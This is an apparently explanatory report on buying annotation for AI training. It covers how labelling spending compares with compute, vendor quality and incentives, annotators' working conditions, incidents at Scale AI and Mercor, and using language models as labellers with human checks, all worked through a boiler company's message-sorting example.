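The OpenAI share is uncertain. The total comes from documents that included projections for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had to assume that the $1 billion of research computing in the accounts was half of what OpenAI spent. Without that assumption, the total is still $4 billion. Scale and Surge, the two largest vendors, together took in about $1.9 billion from all their customers that year, according to *Feeding the machine*. Even if OpenAI had paid all of it, that would be less than half of its computing cost.

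Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, mostly because of Mercor. Total spending can't have grown that fast. If it was about $1.9 billion in 2024, it would have been only about $21 million in 2023, which is implausibly low given that investors valued Scale at nearly $14 billion by early 2024. The figure may be an average of the companies' growth rates, in which a tiny, fast-growing company counts as much as a large one.

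Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume a price of $100 a label. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing, so the labels would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of computing, so the labels would have cost $60,000, or about 167 times as much. Zhu and Kang note that both conclusions would still hold at $10 a label.

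Labelling would cost more than computing at any price above $3.57 an example for MiniMax-M1 and above $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL. SkyRL-SQL's threshold is easy to pass, since five minutes' work at $30 an hour costs $2.50. At that rate, 600 human-written queries would cost $1,500, about four times the cost of computing. The evidence for MiniMax-M1 is weaker because MiniMax hasn't published what it paid for the data, and Zhu and Kang's price applies only if people wrote the labels. Even a labelling cost of $14 million would be about a tenth of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research and development computing in a year, though that total also covers its other models.

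Developers' expenses put an upper limit on their labelling spending, whatever the price of a label. Epoch AI used company documents and press reports to divide three developers' expenses into categories. The last column below combines everything except computing, so it includes salaries, marketing and any purchased data.

| Developer and period | Research and development computing | Everything except computing |
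|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $134 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $120 million |

Unless the computing figures include some data costs, labelling must have cost less than computing at all three companies, whether the annotators were employees or contractors. The Anthropic figures are the least certain, because they come from reports of the company's projections.

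OpenAI also planned to spend far less on data than on training. ForkLog reports that the company intended to spend about $1 billion on experts and training environments in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* puts its expected training costs that year at over $9 billion. OpenAI planned to increase data spending to $8 billion by 2030, but it already planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, according to The Decoder. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast in which data spending falls from $500 million to $200 million a year. That forecast looks out of date because it put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $4 billion, while TechSpot reports that the actual figure was $13.07 billion.

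The highest estimate of data spending comes from investors and industry insiders, who told The Verge that AI developers would spend over $10 billion in 2025. That is still less than the roughly $13 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic alone spent on training, based on the figures above.

Labelling has grown quickly since then. Handshake, one of Mercor's rivals, increased its annualised revenue from AI training from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion later in the year, according to The Information. Spending on computing has also grown. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Part of that went on serving customers. By comparison, Mercor's revenue from all its model-making customers was about $560 million for the first half of the year.

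*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying people to write all the text that 64 models learned from would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. This claim is easy to confuse with Zhu and Kang's, but it is about what writers deserve and doesn't measure what developers spend on annotation.

A narrower version of Zhu and Kang's claim is plausible. Human labels can easily cost more than computing when a developer adapts an existing model to one task and already knows which method works. They probably would have for SkyRL-SQL. The boiler company is in this position. If training its message sorter costs about as much as training SkyRL-SQL did, even the cheapest set of labels, at $1,000, will cost nearly three times as much as the computing.

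## What buyers gain and risk by outsourcing annotation

The cheapest plan for labelling the boiler company's 10,000 messages cost $1,000 and assumed that annotators would be right 80% of the time. A vendor's quote gives the price and delivery date, but the company learns whether the annotators reach 80% only after the labels arrive, and it may not find out until its staff miss an emergency.

### Four ways to get labels

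The company could have its own staff label the messages. At 15 seconds a message, 10,000 messages take about 42 hours. An employee who costs $1,500 a week would cost about $1,560 for the job, not much more than the vendor's $1,000, and would already know what E4 means. A million messages would take that employee two years, while a vendor with 50 annotators could finish them in about two weeks. Outsourcing simple labels mainly helps a buyer get a lot of them quickly.

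On a crowd platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the buyer posts the task, sets the price and checks the work. A managed vendor does most of this for the buyer. It usually employs its annotators directly and puts them in small teams, each with an experienced reviewer. A marketplace such as Mercor finds doctors, lawyers or engineers and pays them as contractors. Many of Mercor's customers have these contractors work on the customer's own software, according to Mercor (2026), so the customer directs much of the work.

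| Source of labels | Speed | Expertise | Control | Confidentiality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Slow to expand | Knows the product | High | Messages stay inside the company | High wages, no vendor's margin |
| Crowd platform | Quick to start | Mostly general | Buyer designs and checks everything but knows little about the workers | Weak, since strangers read the messages | Low pay per task, but the buyer also pays for checking and spam |
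| Managed vendor | Slower to start, then fast | General, with training for the task | Through the vendor's manager | Depends on the vendor's security | Includes review and margin |
| Marketplace of professionals | Depends on how rare the skill is | High | Often direct | One supplier may serve several rivals | Around $130 an hour at Mercor |

These are tendencies, and a careless in-house team can produce worse labels than a good vendor.

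### Comparing labels from different sources

Managed vendors did better than crowd workers in the largest direct comparison of the two. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) compared how four annotation companies and workers on MTurk outlined surgical instruments in the same images from keyhole surgery. The companies assigned 216 annotators and 34 reviewers, while MTurk supplied 708 workers. Only MTurk workers with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate could join, which is stricter than researchers usually require.

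About 20% of the images labelled on MTurk had spam annotations, meaning deliberately poor work submitted for payment, while the companies delivered none. Among the remaining images, the share without a severe error, such as a missed instrument, was at least twice as high for every company as for MTurk. The companies also charged less, at 24.5% to 81.5% of the MTurk price for the same images.

The price difference may not hold elsewhere. The researchers set out to pay the MTurk workers fairly, which many buyers don't, and confidentiality agreements kept them from publishing the companies' names or actual prices. They had also screened the companies for experience and working conditions, so the results are weak evidence about the cheapest vendors. But to keep the comparison fair, they refused to answer the companies' questions about the instructions, so a vendor that can ask questions might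 do even better.

Part of a vendor's price pays for its own review of the labels, which achieved little in this test. When the instructions were detailed, review made no difference to the median quality score at two vendors and raised the score by less than 2% at the other two. More expensive vendors didn't have better reviewers. The boiler company should therefore ask for a price without review and consider spending the difference on its guidelines or its own checks.

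An earlier paper from the same group, *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), estimated that the odds of a severe error were 0.09 times as high for a company's annotator as for an MTurk worker. It also used surgical images and 708 MTurk workers, so the two papers probably share some data and don't count as independent confirmation.

Paying for experts made little difference in a much smaller test. *Calpric* (2020), a project on labelling privacy policies, compared ten law students with ten MTurk workers on the same questions.

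| Annotators | Share of labels accepted | Accuracy | Cost per accepted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 83% | 99% | $8.20 |
| MTurk workers | 81% | 98% | $0.92 |

At these prices, each error avoided by hiring law students would cost about $728. However, the project accepted a label only if eight of the ten people agreed. That rule removes most individual mistakes in both groups, so the test shows that ten ordinary workers can match ten law students on these questions, but one worker might not match one student.

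These results cover outlines and fixed questions, but much of what AI developers now buy is different work, such as rubrics and written replies. Neither result measures the quality of that work or compares an in-house team with a marketplace. Public evidence on both points is scarce. Vendors have little reason to publish unfavourable results, and buyers often regard their data as a trade secret.

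### Why quality stays hidden

Suppose one vendor's labels are 90% accurate and another's are 85% accurate, but the boiler company doesn't know either figure. If an expert relabels 200 messages from each, the difference between the two measured accuracies has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, too large to distinguish the vendors reliably. Checking 800 from each would halve the standard error but, at $0.50 per expert label, would cost $800, nearly as much as the whole order.

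The company can compare them more cheaply by sending both vendors the same 800 messages and having the expert read only those on which they disagree. With two possible labels, one vendor must be right about each disputed message. Where the vendors agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those messages don't affect the difference in their accuracy. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 176 messages. The expert's work then costs $88, and the better vendor should be right about roughly 108 of the disputed messages and the other vendor about 68. This identifies the better vendor but doesn't measure its accuracy, since both may make the same mistakes.

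A good trial also doesn't guarantee good work later, because the buyer is paying for effort it can't observe. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to annotation. In its model, the buyer sets a base payment and a bonus, the annotator decides how much care to take, and the buyer sees only how the annotator did on *n* checked items.

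In one model, an annotator comparing pairs of replies judges a share *θ* of the pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. When the better reply is obvious, the annotator's accuracy is *θ* + (1 − *θ*)/2. An annotator who is right on 80% of such pairs may therefore be judging only 60% of them carefully.

Checking more items catches careless annotators more reliably, but it also lets a calculating annotator aim closer to the pass mark. Suppose the bonus requires 80% correct:

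| Annotator's true accuracy | Chance of passing with 20 checks | Chance of passing with 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 56% |
| 85% | 83% | 93% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |

With 100 checks, an annotator gains almost nothing by improving from 90% to 95% accuracy. The buyer could raise the pass mark to 95%, but an annotator who is 95% accurate would then fail 38% of the time by chance, and would want higher pay to accept that risk.

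Liu and colleagues prove that checking more items reduces this problem only slowly. If the annotator's effort were fixed, the role of luck would shrink exponentially as the number of checked items, *n*, grows. Because the annotator adjusts to the test, the role of luck shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), and so does the buyer's loss compared with being able to see the annotator's effort. Going from 25 checked items to 100 would cut that loss by a little more than half. The proof assumes that annotators know the rules and calculate their best response, which real annotators may do only roughly.

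### How the form of payment changes the work

Paying annotators per item rewards speed. At 5 cents a label, an annotator earns $12 an hour by spending 15 seconds on each message and $18 an hour by spending 10. The rate is the same for long messages, so an annotator earns less per hour by reading past "No rush" to a mention of an elderly father and a cold house.

Hourly payment removes that reward, though the buyer may pay for idle time. It helps less if the vendor still charges by the label. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that a vendor can pay by the hour and still set productivity quotas, much as a call centre does. The boiler company should therefore ask how the vendor charges and how it pays and manages its annotators.

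Paying only for accepted work gives annotators a reason to be careful if the buyer's check is accurate, but a reason to guess what others will choose if the check accepts the majority answer. Paying this way also moves risk onto the annotator. On MTurk, a worker whose submission the buyer rejects is not paid, and their approval rating, which gives access to other tasks, falls.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested several payment offers by randomly assigning 1,000 MTurk workers among them. Each worker looked for 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had planted in an article. The base payment was $0.50.

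| Offer | Mistakes found, compared with base pay alone | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay alone | – | $0.50 |
| Extra $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | $1.50 |
| Extra $1 for finding 75% of the mistakes others found | 1.3 more | $0.97 |
| Base pay, guaranteed for finding one mistake | 1.5 fewer | $0.50 |

The bonus for good work achieved as much as paying everyone more, at about two-thirds of the cost. Workers who got only base pay did less once they no longer feared rejection (last row), which suggests that this fear was part of their motivation.

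The size and terms of the bonus also mattered. In follow-up tests, an offer of 5 cents had little effect, and workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar. Requiring workers to find every mistake that others found didn't produce a significant improvement, perhaps because some gave up. Workers asked to find 25% of the mistakes found by others did better than those asked to find five, although 25% of the total of 20 was also five. Those given the percentage didn't know the total and may have aimed higher to be safe.

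Bonuses also helped workers spot differences between pictures, but had no significant overall effect on transcribing handwriting or speech. The handwriting was easy, and workers paid only the base rate already got 95.2% of the words right. The speech was hard, with 75.4% right, but workers who spent longer on it did no better. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus works only where extra effort improves the result. They suggest running a pilot at a fixed price and checking whether people who take longer do better, though those people may do better because they are more careful, not because they spend more time.

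A bonus might therefore persuade the boiler company's annotators to read each message to the end. It wouldn't teach them what E4 means.

Other research on pay is divided. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) reports that most studies found no link between pay rates and data quality on MTurk, although lower pay slowed recruitment. It also cites one study that found better results with higher pay. Ho and colleagues suggest that many of the earlier tasks were too easy to show a difference, or had instructions that told workers how much effort to make. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* cites a finding that incentives mainly change the work of moderately engaged people, since the most and least committed don't respond much.

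Almost all of these experiments used short tasks that paid cents or a few dollars. The results may not predict how a lawyer earning $85 an hour will respond to a bonus, or how a vendor's employee will respond to a quota. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same annotation task to groups of similar people under hourly pay, pay per item and pay for accepted work, and following them for several weeks.

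### Working conditions

Low pay is unfair to annotators even where it doesn't harm the labels. A 2018 study cited in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) put median earnings on MTurk at $1.77 an hour and the mean at $3.13. Buyers offered an average of $11.58 an hour, according to *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021), but the worst-paid tasks were the most plentiful. The survey argues that someone who needs rent money will take those tasks and skim the instructions to earn more per hour. This is plausible, but the experiments on pay only partly support it.

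Buyers can set a fair price per item by timing the work. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of questions for documenting crowd labour, describes a project that paid annotators $6.25 for each batch of 40 tweets. The project team designed each batch to take no more than 15 minutes, so that annotators would earn at least $25 an hour, and kept checking the times as the work went on.

The best-known dispute over working conditions involves a managed vendor. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that Kenyan workers at an outsourcing company called Sama had taken home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for work that helped make ChatGPT less toxic. They labelled passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hatred, and some said the work had deeply disturbed them. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under its contracts. Sama replied that this rate also covered its other costs and that workers could earn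 up to $3.74 an hour after tax. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

Sama and its workers also disagreed about workload. Workers told TIME they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. A worker reading 250 passages would have an average of just over two minutes for each. Some passages were over 1,000 words long and would take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace. If the workers' account is right, the quota made the job more distressing and left too little time to label the longest passages properly.

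More recent disputes involve better-paid workers. In September 2025, Wired reported that more than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI products through the outsourcing company GlobalLogic had lost their work without warning during a conflict over pay and conditions. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and responsible for working conditions, and that Google audited its suppliers. The same month, a rater told The Guardian that the time allowed for a task that involved fact-checking about 500 words had fallen from 30 minutes to 15.

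In 2026, contractors brought several lawsuits against Mercor. According to an extract published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, they allege that Mercor monitored their computers, shared the resulting data with clients and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor strongly disputes what it calls "speculative claims". Some monitoring helps buyers detect careless work or annotators who secretly use chatbots, but it also records information unrelated to the labels.

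Unclear instructions hurt both buyers and annotators. Rädsch and colleagues surveyed 298 annotators at five companies and found that poor instructions were the most common cause of problems at work, ahead of lapses in concentration (50%) and poor source material (45%). Adding example pictures to the instructions reduced severe errors by a median of 34.4% at the companies and by 13.6% on MTurk. Longer text without pictures didn't help, though the annotators had expected it to. When a rule is vague, annotators paid per accepted item lose time on it and then lose pay for any work that is rejected.

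Turnover also raises costs. If training a new annotator takes four paid hours at $12 an hour, and that person leaves after ten hours of labelling, training adds 2 cents to the cost of each of their 2,400 labels. If the person stays for 100 hours, it adds 0.2 cents per label. The newcomer will probably also make mistakes that the previous annotator had learned to avoid. Sudden cancellations therefore also cost the buyer money if it later needs the same people back.

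### Scale AI and a change of owner

Buyers can also lose a vendor for reasons unrelated to the quality of its labels. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest annotation vendors, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Scale also worked for Meta's competitors, and Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year.

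The customers worried that annotation work would reveal their plans. Instructions for rating legal advice, for example, show that a developer is working on legal advice and what it considers a good answer. Scale said it remained independent and would continue to protect customers' data, and there was no public evidence that Meta had received any of that data. But a customer can't easily verify such a promise, and leaving after a leak wouldn't make the information secret again.

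OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but told Bloomberg that it had started to reduce that work before Meta's investment because it wanted more specialised data. In July 2025, Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Its new chief executive said the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly.

### Mercor and a shared supplier

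Mercor's case shows how several competitors can be exposed at once even when their vendor's owner hasn't changed. In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to connect software to AI models. The code stole passwords and access keys from systems that installed it. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed it was among the victims.

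The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says that the malicious versions appeared on 27 March and were available for about 40 minutes. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected contractors in June, says that the intruder had access from 24 to 30 March, so the versions more likely appeared on 24 March. They led to days of access even though they were available so briefly.

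According to hackers' claims and court filings cited by The Next Web, the intruders took about four terabytes of data, including source code, recorded interviews and identity documents, and may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Mercor says the breach affected sensitive information for only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. These accounts can both be true, since 40,000 is about 0.8% of five million.

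It is less clear what the intruders learned about customers. The Next Web, citing Wired, reports that the breach may have exposed how AI developers select and label their training data. Mercor says the effect on customer information was very limited because many customers use their own platforms. The company has shared the details with each customer but hasn't published them.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. Wired reported that contractors on Meta's projects couldn't log hours during the suspension and that Mercor was trying to find them other work. These contractors lost income even though they had no part in the security failure. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* later reported that Meta had ended the relationship.

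Mercor's other large customers appear to have stayed. In June, the company said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it in recent months. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor no longer counted Meta among those labs. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July. Mercor was then in early talks with investors about a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October. The three labs may have judged the damage small, or they may have had no other supplier that could provide as many experts as quickly.

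Customers that left Scale for another vendor serving the whole industry escaped Meta's influence but still risked a breach that exposes many customers at once. Using two vendors reduces dependence on either but gives intruders two targets. Splitting the work so that neither vendor sees the whole project helps with both problems.

### Training with and without the purchase

Large buyers can test a dataset by training one version of a model with it and one without it, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two on a test set that the vendor hasn't seen.

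Meta described such a test in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It took a model with 8 billion weights, halfway through training, and finished the training on 40 billion tokens, 30% from the dataset under test and 70% from the usual mixture. This costs far less than training a full model for every dataset. But a gain for a small model may not carry over to a large one. Finishing the training on school mathematics problems raised the 8-billion model's score on similar problems by 24%, but made a negligible difference to the version with 405 billion weights, which was already good at them.

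For the boiler company, the fairest test has three versions:

1. The model trained on the 8,000 messages it already has.
2. The same data plus 2,000 messages labelled by the current vendor.
3. The same data plus those 2,000 messages labelled by the new vendor.

Comparing the third version with the first shows whether the purchase is useful, and comparing it with the second shows whether the new vendor's labels are better. Without the second version, the company might credit the new vendor with an improvement that any 2,000 extra labels would have brought.

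A small test set can make the result inconclusive. Suppose it contains 200 urgent messages, and the second version finds 160 of them while the third finds 168. If the third finds 24 that the second missed and misses 16 that the second found, the net gain of eight is only about 1.3 standard errors. Training each version several times would show how much chance in training affects the result, but it wouldn't make up for having too few urgent test messages.

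The company should also choose the trial messages itself, because a vendor can assign its best people to a sample it knows is a test. The company should check that none of the purchased messages closely match the test messages, since memorised answers would make the data look better than they are.

This kind of test measures the value of a dataset as a whole. Liu and colleagues note that it can't evaluate individual annotators of language models, because developers mix each annotator's work with data from many other sources. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the trained model's performance as an indirect and noisy measure of annotation quality. A company that finds no improvement still has to read some of the labels to learn whether they are wrong or are correct but no longer needed.

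### Contract terms for each risk

A contract can set who pays for poor labels, but the buyer still has to check the labels to find out how good they are. Suppose the vendor promises 90% accuracy, and the company relabels a random 200 messages from each batch and accepts the batch if it finds no more than 27 errors. This test will reject about 4% of batches that are 90% accurate. It will accept only about 1% of batches that are 80% accurate, but nearly a third of those that are 85% accurate. The contract should therefore state the sample size and the error limit as well as the promised accuracy. A random sample of 200 is a poor measure of how many urgent messages were missed, so the contract also needs a separate limit for those.

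| Risk | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Poor labels discovered late | Delivery in batches, a stated acceptance test, and free correction of batches that fail |
| Unclear instructions | A paid pilot, a deadline for answering annotators' questions, and payment by the buyer for rework after it changes a rule |
| Rushed work | A minimum hourly rate for annotators, no quota below the time measured in the pilot, and access to timing records |
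| Hidden subcontractors or chatbots | The buyer's consent before the vendor uses either |
| Turnover and sudden cancellation | A stable core team, notice before the work stops, and payment for work already done |
| Leaks | Names removed from messages, access only for people on the project, deletion afterwards, and prompt notice of any breach |
| A competitor buys into the vendor | Notice of the change and a right to leave without penalty |
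| Difficulty in changing vendor | Ownership of the guidelines, every original label and the annotator codes, in a format that others can use |
| Data that belong to someone else | A guarantee that the vendor has the right to sell the data, and compensation if it doesn't |

The terms can conflict. A vendor that has to correct a batch for free may refuse to pay its annotators for the failed work, so the contract should require the vendor to pay for honest work even when the batch fails. Detailed timing records help expose impossible quotas, but they also increase the monitoring that Mercor's contractors object to. Recording the time spent on each item is usually enough, without recording the annotator's screen.

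No contract term can make leaked information secret again, and compensation is worth little if the vendor can't pay it. A $1,000 order gives the boiler company little bargaining power, so it will probably have to accept most of a vendor's standard terms. It can still remove customers' names before sending anything, order the first 1,000 labels separately, and check them before paying for the other 9,000.

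## When models do the labelling

The boiler company could also have a language model label its messages. A model annotator reads the guidelines and a message, then returns a label, usually for less than a cent. The company can let the model label everything, have people check the model's labels, or use routing, which means keeping the labels the model is confident about and sending the other messages to people.

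Suppose a model labels all 10,000 messages for $80. It labels 8,000 with high confidence and gets 96% of those right, which leaves 320 errors. It gets only 60% of the other 2,000 right, which adds another 800 errors.

With routing, people label those 2,000 messages instead. Two annotators read each one, and if they disagree, a third decides. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, this step costs $464 and leaves 208 errors, so the whole plan costs $544 and leaves 528 errors. But messages that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowd workers disagreed more on texts that language models also disagreed on. If annotators are right only 70% of the time on the 2,000 hard messages, they need the third vote more often, and the whole plan costs $564 and leaves 752 errors.

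| Plan | Cost | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels everything | $80 | 1,120 |
| Model labels, people check every label | About $790 | About 200 to 770 |
| Routing, people 80% right on hard messages | $544 | 528 |
| Routing, people 70% right on hard messages | $564 | 752 |
| People only, third vote on disagreement | $2,320 | 1,040 |
| Experts only | $5,000 | 500 |

The second row assumes a reviewer spends ten seconds on each message. Its range comes from the review experiment described earlier, in which people caught 82% of typing errors but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. Most of a model's errors are of the latter kind, so the result would probably be closer to 770.

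Routing helps only if people label the model's low-confidence messages more accurately than the model does. If the model were right on 80% of those messages, its labels would leave 400 errors. Replacing them with the votes of annotators who are each right 70% of the time would cost $484 and leave 432 errors.

### Accuracy and price in September 2026

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared models on a total of 7,977 items from 18 text tasks, such as recognising emotions, misinformation and politeness. The models received instructions but no training examples. One of them, Jev, is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted label and can't write text.

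The table shows six of the models. The scores are medians over the 15 tasks in the researchers' main comparisons. F1 here is the average over a task's categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The last two columns cover the items on which a model's reported confidence was at least 90%.

| Model | F1 | Cost per 1,000 items | Share of items with 90% confidence | Accuracy on those items |
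|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.3 | $7.90 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.9 | $6.08 | 26% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.9 | $0.86 | 74% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.9 | $0.44 | 19% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.1 | $0.055 | 82% | 66% |
| Jev | 58.1 | $0.027 | 38% | 82% |

Fable 5.1 cost nearly 300 times as much as Jev, the cheapest system with a price (some small models ran on the university's own computers). Price was a poor guide to accuracy, since Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median score at about a ninth of Fable's price. Jev's median accuracy was 61%, and it trailed the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 points.

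These scores are low partly because the tasks are subjective, and trained annotators disagree about them too. But human labels still have value here. On 9 of the 17 tasks that allow the comparison, the best of the 2026 models scored lower than the result published several years earlier for a small model trained on human labels.

The company also needs to test a model's confidence before relying on it. Gemma was at least 90% confident about most items but right on only two-thirds of them. Jev's confidence was more informative on most tasks but failed badly on one about empathy in support conversations, where it was highly confident about 78% of the items and right on 38% of those. The invented model is sure of 80% of messages and right on 96% of those, and no model in the table matched that. Urgency may be easier to judge than empathy, but the company would have to test that on a few hundred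 messages with careful human labels.

Routing can also send doubtful items to a better model. Keeping Jev's label when its confidence was at least 80%, and using Gemini 3.8 Flash for the rest, gave a median accuracy of 67.4%. Gemini alone reached 67.8%, but the combination cost 56% as much. *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes an older variant, in which three small specialised models vote and a large model is used only when they disagree.

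### What happens when people check a model's labels

People tend to accept a label that is already on the screen. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a model. The suggestions made annotators more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but didn't make them faster.

This also distorts tests of the model. When the researchers scored the models against labels that people had made with the models' help, F1 for some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company that has staff approve a model's labels and then measures the model's accuracy against them will overestimate that accuracy.

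In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what a text reveals about its writer, annotators made their own judgement before seeing the model's. The model's judgement could still help them find things they had missed. For example, the human annotator overlooked that the Italian remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggested a vegetarian speaker. This order protects against anchoring on the model's answer, but the company has to pay for a full human label.

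It is cheaper to have people check only the labels most likely to be wrong. In *ACT as Human* (2025), Lin, Shi and colleagues had a model label a dataset and then estimate the chance that each label was wrong. People reviewed the labels with the highest estimates. The researchers then trained small models on the resulting labels and measured the models' accuracy on test data.

| Task | Human labels only | Model labels only | Model labels, partly checked | Share checked |
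|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 88.7% | 81.6% | 88.0% | 11.5% |
| Pictures of clothing | 93.0% | 82.9% | 89.7% | 21.8% |
| Pictures of cars | 87.9% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 9.6% |
| Emotion in tweets | 81.8% | 79.0% | 81.4% | 18.0% |
| Irony in tweets | 70.2% | 60.7% | 68.5% | 33.8% |
| Questions about medical scans | 67.8% | 61.0% | 67.7% | 30.2% |

Training on the model's labels alone lowered scores by up to 10.15 percentage points. When people checked between about 10% and 34% of the items, the drop was less than 2 points on every dataset except the clothing pictures.

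The researchers made two choices that favoured the method. They set the share of items to check equal to the labelling model's actual error rate, which a company starting a new project wouldn't know, and they treated human labels as correct. On the other hand, they used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for the labelling, and a current model's labels might need less checking.

Some of the recovery came from the way the researchers used the labels in training. If *π* is the chance that an item gets a human review, the loss for a reviewed item is

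loss with the model's label + (loss with the human label − loss with the model's label) / *π*

A correction to an item with a 50% chance of review therefore counts twice, to represent similar items that nobody reviewed. This works badly when *π* is tiny, because a correction to an item with a 2% chance of review counts 50 times and can dominate training. One such version reached only 11.5% accuracy on the cars. The versions in the table kept *π* close to 1 for the reviewed items and added a tuning setting to the loss. Ordinary training on the same partly checked labels reached only 61.8% on the medical questions, and the tuning setting presumably explains why the versions in the table did better.

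### How HyPAC chooses what to send to people

Checking the most suspicious labels doesn't tell the company how many errors will remain. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, offer a way to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. Their method, published in February, uses a cheap model, a dearer and more accurate one, and people. Each message gets an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, for example one minus the average probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer. Two thresholds, *u*₁ and *u*₂, then decide who labels the message:

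- The cheap model labels it if the score is at most *u*₁.
- The dearer model labels it if the score is above *u*₁ but at most *u*₂.
- A person labels it if the score is above *u*₂.

Raising either threshold saves money but usually lets more errors through. To set them, the company takes a calibration sample of messages with human labels and tries many pairs of thresholds. For each pair it counts the errors that routing would have left, then adds a margin for luck:

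upper bound = observed error rate + 1.645 × *s* / √*m*

Here *m* is the number of messages in the sample, and *s* is the standard deviation of the errors, counting each message as 1 if its label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The factor 1.645 gives 95% confidence. If people label only a random 90% of the sample, each error they find counts as 1/0.9. The method discards every pair whose upper bound is over the limit and chooses the cheapest of the rest.

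Suppose the company sets a limit of 5% and has 500 calibration messages:

| *u*₁ and *u*₂ | Sent to people | Errors in 500 | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 30% | 10 | 2.0% | 3.0% | Yes |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 20% | 16 | 3.2% | 4.5% | Yes |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 12% | 22 | 4.4% | 5.9% | No |

The second pair wins. The third is cheaper and its observed error rate is under 5%, but that could easily be luck.

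The guarantee is that, with 95% probability over the choice of calibration sample, the error rate on new messages will be within the limit. Of the several assumptions it depends on, the most doubtful for the boiler company is that human labels are always correct. HyPAC would count only the models' errors, which are 3.2% of all messages in both the second row and the running example. Including annotators' mistakes raises the running example's error rate to 5.3%, or to 7.5% if the hard cases lower annotators' accuracy to 70%.

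The calibration messages must also resemble the new ones, so thresholds set on summer messages may fail in winter. A provider that updates its model would also invalidate the calibration. Although the paper says the guarantee needs no assumptions about model quality, its proof requires the more expensive model to be at least as accurate as the cheaper one at every level of uncertainty. Because the limit applies to all messages together, the models could miss a large share of the urgent ones without exceeding it.

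On five sets of questions in general knowledge, mathematics, logic and programming, HyPAC kept the average error between 3.3% and 4.5%, under the 5% limit. On the logic puzzles, the error averaged 4.5% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across runs, so a fair number of runs probably exceeded the limit, though small test sets may explain some of the excess. The company should therefore test its final thresholds on a fresh sample.

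The reported savings of 46% to 86% are a poor guide to savings on wages, because Zeng and colleagues counted a human answer as 32,768 tokens, the longest answer they allowed a model to write. A real project would have to redo the calculation with its own prices.

### Why model errors are riskier than their rate suggests

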